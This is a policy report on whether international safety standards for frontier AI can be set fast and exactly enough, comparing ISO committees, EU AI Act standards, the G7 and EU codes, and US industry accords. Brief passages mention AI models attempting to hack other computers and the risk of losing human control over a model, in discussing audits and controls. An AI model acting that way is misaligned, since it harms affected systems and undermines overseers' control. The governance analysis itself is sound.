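# Whether International AI Safety Standards Can Be Set Fast Enough and Specified Well Enough

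## The question Ho and colleagues raised, and how to judge an answer

International AI safety standards are published documents, agreed across countries, that set out how companies should build, test and release AI systems. This report concerns standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write computer programs, generate images and reason about scientific problems. A company can train such a model in one country and sell access to it in most others, and an accident or misuse can cause harm far from where the developer is based. A government therefore cannot fully protect its citizens by regulating only its own developers, which is the main argument for international safety rules.

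Ho, Barnhart and colleagues developed that argument in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023), which sketched four possible institutions: a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus on opportunities and risks, an Advanced AI Governance Organization to set standards and help countries apply them, a Frontier AI Collaborative to widen access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project to do technical research. They left open whether new or existing bodies should fill these roles. Of the eleven authors, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe were at Google DeepMind, Miles Brundage was at OpenAI, and most of the others held university posts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in Montréal.

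Ho and colleagues question whether the Governance Organization could set standards fast enough. Countries take a long time to agree on standards and the technology changes quickly, so an organisation that writes safety rules for advanced AI may always be writing them for models that have already been superseded. They conclude that it may be difficult to establish "reliable standards" if AI progress continues at its present rate, but they do not say what would make a standard reliable. A standard can fail by arriving too late, or by arriving in time but leaving people to guess whether a particular model meets it.

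### The organisation and its precedents

One of the two objectives Ho and colleagues gave the Governance Organization was to spread regulation across countries and harmonise it. They argued that international standards help by sparing each national regulator from having to work out which safety rules are necessary, putting pressure on those who have not yet adopted such rules, and making international frameworks easier to develop. The organisation would also help countries put the standards into practice. That help could have commercial value, since future regulations might limit access to powerful AI in places that govern it badly.

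The other objective was to monitor compliance where states have reason to undercut one another's rules. Monitoring can be more or less intrusive. In the mildest form, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A more intrusive body checks whether each country has adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them. In the most intrusive form, inspectors might visit large data centres, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues did not say how intrusive monitoring should be, but they observed that agreement gets harder as monitoring gets more intrusive.

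Ho and colleagues pointed to three existing bodies for the middle of the scale: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. How these bodies work in practice gives some idea of what a similar AI organisation could achieve.

FATF has the widest reach. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its Recommendations, by its own count. Assessors still review individual countries, with reports on Canada and Türkiye in 2026. FATF (2012) adopted the current Recommendations in February 2012 and has updated them regularly since, most recently in June 2026. But it expects countries to carry them out through measures adapted to their own circumstances, so countries share an aim while their rules vary a good deal.

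ICAO's standards are more technical. ICAO manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and getting from a first proposal to formal adoption typically takes about two years, though urgent proposals can go faster.

The IMO's history is the most instructive about speed because its earlier procedure for amending treaties failed. According to IMO's *Conventions*, amendments to the early shipping treaties took effect only after a set share of the member governments, usually two thirds, had accepted them. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety of life at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. The IMO then introduced "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless enough governments object first. For most of the technical annexes of the 1974 safety treaty, the threshold is more than a third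 of the governments, or governments whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. The IMO has also moved towards firmer monitoring, making its audits of member states mandatory in January 2016.

Two years is quick for a treaty body but slow for AI. Ho and colleagues remarked in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. If that pace holds, an ICAO-style process that began the day a frontier model came out would produce a rule about a year after the model had become outdated. Ships and aircraft stay in service for decades, so most are still in use when a rule arrives two years later. Tacit acceptance would also help less than one might hope, because it shortens the wait for governments to consent to a finished text, and a voluntary AI standard has no such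 wait. The time needed for a voluntary standard goes into drafting the text and getting the drafters to agree on it.

### Why the standards might not keep up

The first obstacle Ho and colleagues identify is speed. Standard setting tends to be slow, especially when many countries and many kinds of participant have a say, while progress at the frontier is rapid and hard to predict. A companion article, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), adds that the public sector has limited capacity on frontier AI. Faster procedures alone would not fix this, since an organisation can abolish half of its voting stages and still have nobody able to write the standard.

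Scope is another difficulty. Billions of people already use AI, and no international body could sensibly oversee all of it, so Ho and colleagues wanted the organisation to concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks. Someone must then distinguish those systems from the tools that anyone may use, and that distinction will change over time.

Later definitions of frontier AI show how hard it is to specify which models a standard should cover. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary promises by AI developers, the term covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can therefore drop out of scope when a better one appears, even though it is no less dangerous than before. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*,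 used a definition from earlier work that covers highly capable foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This keeps the dangerous model in scope, but nobody can say which models the standard covers until somebody has decided what counts as dangerous and found a way to check for it.

Ho and colleagues also considered how to get states to join. They thought that broad agreement about the risks would help, along with money and technical support. They noted that many states outside FATF's full membership adopt its standards because they see them as in their own interest. Stronger inducements could include giving participating states access to advanced AI or computing resources. States might also restrict imports of AI from countries without the organisation's certificate, much as they close their airspace to flights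 from places that lack ICAO certification. Ho and colleagues were more pessimistic about arms-control-style agreements, since states may fear that others will cheat in secret or that inspections will expose their own secrets.

Ho and colleagues, though, gave the task of building agreement about the risks to a different institution, the Commission on Frontier AI. They discussed the shortage of research on the risks of advanced AI mainly in their section on that commission. They compared the field with climate science, where the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. They did not go on to claim that tests of AI models are too immature to support a standard. They listed the evaluation of AI systems among the things that safety researchers should work on, and their case against the Governance Organization rests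 on speed, scope and incentives.

The shortage of evidence still matters for standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped guide, describes an *evidence dilemma* in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Standards committees face the same dilemma, and a faster procedure only partly solves it, because a rule issued quickly can still be wrong.

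### The remedies on offer

Ho and colleagues described their remedies in a few sentences. They suggested that the Governance Organization may need to work with expert bodies that move faster than it does. It may also need expedited ways of setting standards, though they did not describe one or say how fast it would have to be. Where a risk is urgent, a small group of states could act first, either those with frontier developers or aligned states with the relevant expertise. Broad membership would matter more where the aim is long-term consensus.

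They also saw that a small group of aligned countries, though it can decide more easily, may find it harder to bring in other countries later. If one of those countries has its own frontier developers, the group's rule won't cover some of the models it was meant for.

Fort later rated three possible groupings on responsiveness and legitimacy. The eleven original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries and the European Union) scored high on responsiveness and low on legitimacy. A grouping as inclusive as the international standards committee for AI scored the reverse, and one that included both the United States and China scored in the middle on both. These ratings are one analyst's judgements, but the pattern is plausible, and Fort concluded from it that the right grouping depends on the rule. Safety thresholds for frontier models, which reflect how much risk a society will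 accept, suit like-minded countries. The United States and China might be able to agree on plans for responding to incidents.

Fort's candidates for the expert role were the AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. By August 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada each had one. These institutes have both technical staff and the standing of a public body, so they are the most obvious answer to Ho's worry about public-sector capacity. Some have since changed their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and their joint network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

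### What a standard can ask for

People use "standard" loosely in this debate. Here it means a published, agreed document that states requirements, guidance or methods. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract relies on it, and Fort notes that policymakers can make it binding by referring to it in regulation. "Norm" is broader and covers any agreed expectation of conduct, including codes and principles that are less exact than a standard.

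The kind of demand a document makes matters most for Ho and colleagues' doubt. A process requirement concerns how an organisation works, whatever its model can do. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces an example, Commitment VI of the Seoul text, in which developers promise to keep reviewing their internal governance and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the commitments. An auditor could check most of this from documents and interviews, without examining a model.

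A test-based requirement depends on a measured result. Suppose a rule forbids companies to release any model that scores above a threshold on a test of how much it helps a novice make a biological weapon. This test is an evaluation, meaning a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. Before the rule can work, somebody has to build the test, set the threshold, and get everyone to run the test the same way.

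A reporting duty requires a company to disclose something. In Commitment VIII of the Seoul text, developers promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks of their models. Because of the words "if at all", a developer that involves no outsiders can keep the promise by saying so.

Rapid progress affects some of these demands more than others. The duty to put somebody in charge of risk stays the same whichever model the company is training, but a pass mark can lose its meaning as soon as models become too capable for the test. Pass marks are therefore the demand most exposed to the problem that Ho and colleagues described, even though the public would learn the most about a particular model from them.

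### Two yardsticks

Ho and colleagues did not say how anyone would recognise success. The two yardsticks that follow are this reference's own.

A norm is fast enough if its makers publish it, and can revise it, before newer systems supersede the ones it describes. The time available therefore depends on how quickly developers replace their models. Revision matters as much as publication, because a norm that is published promptly but left unchanged for years will still become outdated. A norm that describes no particular system, such as a duty to keep a risk register, meets this test almost automatically.

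A norm is specified well enough if two competent assessors, working separately, reach the same verdict on the same model. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives its own committees similar advice. Its 2016 guide, *Conformity assessment for standards writers*, calls for requirements precise enough that everyone interprets them the same way, with limits and tolerances where relevant. A test method should cover how to prepare samples, how to use equipment, what data to record and the criteria for acceptance. ISO also wants a standard to work equally well for a manufacturer, a customer or an independent body. For AI, this means a developer and a government institute should reach the same verdict when they apply the same standard to the same model.

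Agreement of this sort is a minimum requirement, because two assessors who share a bad test can agree perfectly and both be wrong. With process requirements, two auditors may both confirm that a company keeps its risk register without learning anything about its model. The criteria also conflict, since a rule that names the test, the score and the procedure gives two assessors their best chance of agreeing but takes longer to write and is the most likely to need rewriting when the next model comes out.

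## The formal route: standards committees and how long they take

A government or company that wants an international standard for AI normally goes to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two run a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in April 2018. It is the closest existing body to the standard-setting part of the organisation Ho and colleagues described.

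### From proposal to publication

A project begins when the committee's members vote to accept a proposal. Experts in a working group then write a draft. ISO (2020) tells its delegates that they may circulate new versions until they are satisfied. The committee can comment on the draft or skip that stage. Every national member of ISO may then vote on the draft in the enquiry ballot, the main vote, which is sometimes followed by a ballot on the final text. The times below come from Standards Norway's training slides, *Opplæringstrinn II*, and an ISO planning chart.

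| Stage | Who acts | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on starting the project | 12-week ballot, sometimes 8 |
| Preparatory | Working-group experts write the draft | No set ballot |
| Committee (optional) | Committee members comment | 8 weeks, sometimes 12 or 16 |
| Enquiry | All national members may vote | 8 weeks for translation, then a 12-week ballot |
| Approval (skipped by default) | National members vote on the final text | 8-week ballot |
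| Publication | ISO's staff prepare the text | About 4 months, or 5 including an approval ballot |

A project's time limits start when the members approve the proposal. On the default path, it has up to 24 months to reach the enquiry draft and up to 36 to reach publication. Ballots, translation and publishing take about ten of those 36 months. Writing the text and settling comments take roughly the other two years, so shorter ballots would save only a little time. The fastest path, which goes straight from the approved proposal to the enquiry ballot, takes about nine months. It is realistic only when somebody already has a nearly finished text.

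After publication, ISO's members review an International Standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

ISO also publishes documents that follow a shorter route and need less agreement than a full standard. A Technical Specification suits a subject that is still developing, and a Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent need. A Technical Report only gives information and contains no requirements. An International Workshop Agreement comes from an open workshop instead of a committee.

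### Who votes

Countries vote in SC 42 through their national standards bodies. Companies have no vote, but their employees can take part through a national body. Under ISO rules, a draft needs two thirds of the committee's participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast against to pass the enquiry ballot, so no single country can veto a text.

China votes on the standards drafted by ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. An early presentation by the committee lists China among its 22 participating members at the time, and participating members must vote at the enquiry stage. In November 2024 a Chinese expert, Ning Sun, was leading one of the working groups, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). China also has a national committee that mirrors SC 42. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, counted more than 400 representatives at that committee's three-day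 meeting in December 2025. The United States provides SC 42's secretariat and chair. ISO lists the OECD, the European Commission and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, as liaison organisations, which take part without a vote.

SC 42 therefore already brings the United States and China together, but its texts have to be acceptable to both of them and to many other members.

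### ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for organisations

The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study justifying it in April 2020 and approved the project in October 2020. ISO and the IEC published the standard in December 2023, 38 months later. OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months before the project started and GPT-4 nine months before the standard was published.

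ISO/IEC 42001 sets process requirements for organisations that adopt it. They must run what the standard calls an AI management system, which includes writing an AI policy and assigning responsibilities. They must assess the risks of their AI systems and the systems' likely effects on people, then choose controls to deal with them. They must also audit themselves and correct the faults they find.

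A certificate shows that an outside auditor has found that this management system meets the standard for the activities the certificate covers. It is weak evidence about any particular model, because each developer decides for itself how much risk to accept. One certified developer could release a model that another would have kept back.

The standard's breadth helps explain why it sets no limit on what a model may do. Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) describes the standard as applying to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size or type. A limit on dangerous capabilities would mean little to a bank that bought a customer-service chatbot, but it might be the most important part of the standard for the company that trained the underlying model.

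The usual defence of process requirements is that they last longer. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, makes a similar argument. It advises clients still waiting for European AI standards to concentrate on "durable measures" such as data governance, risk management and bias testing, so that later changes to the standards would require only small adjustments. ISO/IEC 42001 gives this argument some support. SC 42 approved the project two years before ChatGPT came out, and Europe still considered the standard worth adopting in 2026. But it has lasted partly because so little in it depends on what models can do. A developer can follow its risk-assessment procedure fully and still miss a capability that nobody thought to look for.

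### What SC 42 is doing about testing

SC 42 has been extending its work towards tests. As of July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and had 48 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), on Luxembourg's official standards portal. The documents published since the start of 2025 include a taxonomy for transparency, a specification on explaining AI systems and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

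The work on testing was less advanced. The portal listed the ISO/IEC 42119 series, *Testing of AI*, as under development, along with a standard on evaluating language-processing systems and another on what data AI incident reports should contain. Two other projects covered the risks of generative AI and the quality of its output, and both had "guidance" in their titles. Guidance can improve practice, but it sets no requirements that an assessor could fail a model for not meeting. No title on the list mentioned frontier or general-purpose models.

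### The timetable beside a benchmark

ARC-AGI-2 shows how quickly a pass mark based on a capability test can go out of date. It is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reports a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the test's organiser, ARC Prize, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

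The leading model's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose nearly to the top of the scale in 18 months, half of the 36 that ISO allows for a standard on its default path. If SC 42 had approved a project in May 2025 to require extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on the benchmark, the enquiry draft could have arrived as late as May 2027 and the standard as late as May 2028. By then the 50% mark would have been useless for telling the most capable models apart. On the nine-month path, the standard would have come out in February 2026, at most nine months before the leading model nearly reached the top of the scale.

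Other thresholds may last longer than the one in this example. ARC-AGI-2's designers chose puzzles that the models of the day could barely solve, and puzzle-solving is not in itself dangerous. A threshold tied to a specific harm can stay useful after models pass it. If a rule requires safeguards for any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the rule matters more once such a model exists. The test behind the rule can still go out of date if every new model gets full marks or if the questions no longer represent the real task.

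### Europe sets a deadline

The European Union has tried to make a standards committee work to a deadline. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes requirements on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the technical detail. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for writing these standards.

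The Commission made its first request in May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, and asked for the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. That same month, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), a trade-union newsletter, noted that JTC 21 had declined to develop two of the key standards jointly with ISO and the IEC. Reusing international standards was not always possible either, because the Commission wanted them as a basis only where they were compatible with the Act's purpose and approach.

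JTC 21 missed the April deadline. On 23 June 2025 the Commission issued a replacement request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which covered ten topics from risk management to cybersecurity. It asked for "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods of testing where applicable, which is close to asking that two assessors be able to reach the same verdict. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, which JTC 21 also missed. In its September slides for EU governments, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), the committee gave the new deadline as August 2026, a year later.

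The slides attribute the delay to the technical difficulty of the standards, the time it takes to build consensus and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who has edited several SC 42 documents, gave similar reasons. He added that the regulator was asking for standards in areas with no state of the art to write down.

Smith also pointed out that the revision of Europe's cement standard had gone on for more than a decade. Cement technology changes slowly, which suggests that much of the delay comes from how Europe makes standards that carry legal weight, and would remain even if AI progress slowed.

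### Speed against consensus

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to get the standards out by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts already active in the work finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each draft for information and final comments before public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, the draft would skip the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that JTC 21 would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

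Several committee members objected. CMS reported their warning that the package could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Some drafters thought the package would probably do serious harm to standardisation itself. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which the committee was finding it hardest to agree.

The objectors had a point about quality as well as fairness. Outsiders are likely to spot ambiguous requirements during a public enquiry. If their comments have to wait for a second edition, companies may follow a text with known faults for the life of the first, while the law presumes that they comply. The boards could answer that the enquiry was still open to all national members, and that the usual procedure had already missed two deadlines, leaving companies without a standard to rely on.

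Later events have not settled the argument. The first standard to come through, EN 18286 on quality management, was already about to enter its enquiry when the boards announced the package, so its progress is weak evidence about the small drafting group. The enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18286*. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. It therefore took almost a year from the start of public consultation until companies could rely on the standard in law.

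### The law waits for the standards

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, with the standards still missing, the Commission proposed to postpone them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, or on fixed dates at the latest (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Telecoms industry groups wanted a full year after the standards were in place. The European consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about any delay.

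Parliament approved an amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The final law drops the link to the standards and keeps only the dates. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives the late standards as one reason for the postponement, along with member states' delays in setting up their own authorities. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

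Ho and colleagues worried that standards would fall behind the technology. In Europe, late standards also delayed a law that Parliament and the Council had already passed. Fixed dates should in theory prevent another delay, but the original date was also fixed. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the changes as "more cosmetic than real". She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

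EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard under the Act on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated that day. The drafts on risk management, logging, human oversight, datasets, bias and cybersecurity were all unfinished. The cybersecurity draft entered its enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027, just after the boards' target. EN 18286 is another set of process requirements, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The risk-management draft is also largely about process and is late, so process standards are not necessarily quicker to write.

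The process is also hard to follow from outside because draft standards are confidential while the committee works on them. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Almost all of this concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, so it is better evidence about speed than about frontier safety. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and pointed companies to a code of practice instead. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems took almost 41 months from request to legal effect. At the same pace, a request for general-purpose models made in December 2026 would lead to a first standard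 taking effect in the spring of 2030. JTC 21 might be faster the second time, with more experienced drafters and a final law to work from, but it would have to be several times faster to keep up with models that are replaced every year.

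## Quicker routes: codes, company reports and smaller groups

The European code of practice for general-purpose models is one of several attempts to get rules for AI without waiting for a standards committee. The G7 countries published a code of conduct in 2023 and later had companies report on how they follow it. In the autumn of 2026, the largest American developers began making agreements among themselves and with the White House. Each of these efforts produced or promised a text within months. They differ much more in how exact the text is and in who checks that companies follow it.

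### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's reports

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and published its International Code of Conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The code lists 11 actions developers should take, including assessing risks throughout a system's life, publishing what the system can and cannot do, and supporting international technical standards.

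The G7 could agree so quickly partly because the actions are so general. For example, developers should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents", but the code does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A developer that had not reported a serious accident after a year could still claim to be working towards reporting it.

The G7 later asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way of monitoring who follows the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* turns the 11 actions into structured questions on subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The OECD tested the questions in 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries and launched the framework on 7 February 2025, 15 months after the code. The first round produced 25 reports. *How are AI developers managing risks?*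 (2025), the OECD's analysis of those reports, found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society as a whole. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still rare outside some of those firms.

The OECD publishes the reports, which are companies' own accounts of what they do. Taking part does not mean that the OECD has endorsed or certified a company.

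The OECD describes the answers as "comparable information". Readers can compare which subjects companies discuss, but comparing how well they handle them is much harder. Suppose two developers are asked how they test for risks before release. One describes outside experts who spent weeks trying to make the model misbehave. The other describes a large set of automated tests and a committee that reviewed the results. Both have answered properly, but a reader cannot tell which model is safer, because the developers did not run the same test or say what result would have stopped the release. Either answer could also count as the "appropriate measures" against risk that the code asks for, so a developer would practically have to admit to doing nothing before a reader could identify a breach.

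There is still a decent case for reporting as a first step. It takes few resources, and employees, customers and journalists can hold a company to practices it has described in public. Annual updates can also reveal when a company drops a practice it used to describe. The reports may also help the formal committees by showing drafters what developers already do. All this depends on somebody using the reports to write something more exact.

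So far the OECD has put more effort into attracting new participants. It launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot in seven countries. The new version has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, covers AI agents and is easier for small companies to complete (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator RATP. Google, Anthropic and Meta were not on the list, though a company can report without having pledged. Reports submitted by 1 September 2026 will feed into the OECD's next review. With a wider range of participants, the public learns more about how organisations use AI, but little more about the few models that could do the most damage.

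### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was also written quickly, and it is considerably more exact. The AI Act called for the code, and the European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere commented on successive drafts. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

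That is a little over nine months, compared with 38 for ISO/IEC 42001. The main difference was that nobody voted. When participants disagreed, the chairs could decide what the next draft contained. This gave the chairs much power, and some civil-society groups complained that the large developers had better access to the chairs than everyone else had.

The code's chapter on safety and security covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. Developers must assess four risks in particular:

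- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over the model

They must also send the AI Office a report on each model, and in most cases they must bring in outside evaluators.

The chapter is much more exact than the Hiroshima code, for example in its rules on incidents. Once a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Two assessors with access to the developer's records should usually agree on whether it met the deadline.

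They would have more trouble deciding whether a model was safe enough to release. The code requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk, based largely on what a model can do, and to explain which tiers they consider acceptable. But each developer decides where the tiers begin and end, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about identical models and both comply, as they could under ISO/IEC 42001.

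Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still show the AI Office in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. From August 2026, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models under the Act. The OECD has no comparable power over a company that sends it a poor report or no report.

### A standards body run by developers

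American developers spent much of 2026 proposing a standards body of their own. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if needed. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind that month.

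OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan's summary of a report in The Information (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). They had first wanted federal oversight, but decided to go ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

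Without government backing, the new body would lack much of what makes FINRA work. The law requires most American brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. FINRA can also fine its members or expel them from the industry. As of late September, the three developers had not said what enforcement powers the Standards Authority would have, and no law would require a rival to join. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the effectiveness of a FINRA-style regulator would depend on design choices.

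The planned work is nonetheless closer to a real safety standard than anything in the Hiroshima code. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 relayed reports in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) that the Authority would turn developers' voluntary promises into specific standards of practice. It would also support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and decide what qualifications auditors need. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, which is currently the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. The reports named no test or pass mark.

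OpenAI was meanwhile asking for more than self-regulation. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and said the company preferred "meaningful action over policy perfection" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). On 21 September, OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global standards, building on the national institutes that already test AI. According to Stan, the request concerns AI systems that improve themselves. Governments would still have to agree on when a system counts as improving itself, and on what test result should make a developer stop. OpenAI is also involved in the Appia Foundation, which aims to make safety practices compatible across companies and jurisdictions, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

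### The White House Accord

On 29 September, eight days after OpenAI's request, President Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

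The Accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator that checks them from outside.
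4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). The companies will also aim to have their board committees meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors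 to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have gone from a signed promise to minimum standards in four months, far faster than any other route for frontier developers. But the standards are internal, so each company could write its own. The published commitments do not require the six companies to agree on a common minimum or to let outsiders read their standards.

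The auditors' task is also loosely defined. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, they assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose one developer intends to catch every attempt by its model to break into another computer, while another intends to review a sample of such attempts once a month. Both could pass their audits, though the second would miss many attempts that the first would catch. The quoted text lists areas of risk but no test, score or capability level that would require a company to hold a model back.

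### What a small group gains and loses

The American arrangements are narrower than the small group of states Ho and colleagues had in mind, because one involves a single government and the other involves none. The table shows how long each route takes and which developers it leaves out.

| Arrangement | Who settles the text | Time | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | G7 governments | 5 months | No major Chinese developer on the 2026 list of pledges to report |
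| EU code of practice | Independent chairs, after wide consultation | 9 months | Meta; no Chinese developer among the first signatories |
| Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | About 6 months or more from Hassabis's proposal to the planned launch | All other developers, at the planning stage |
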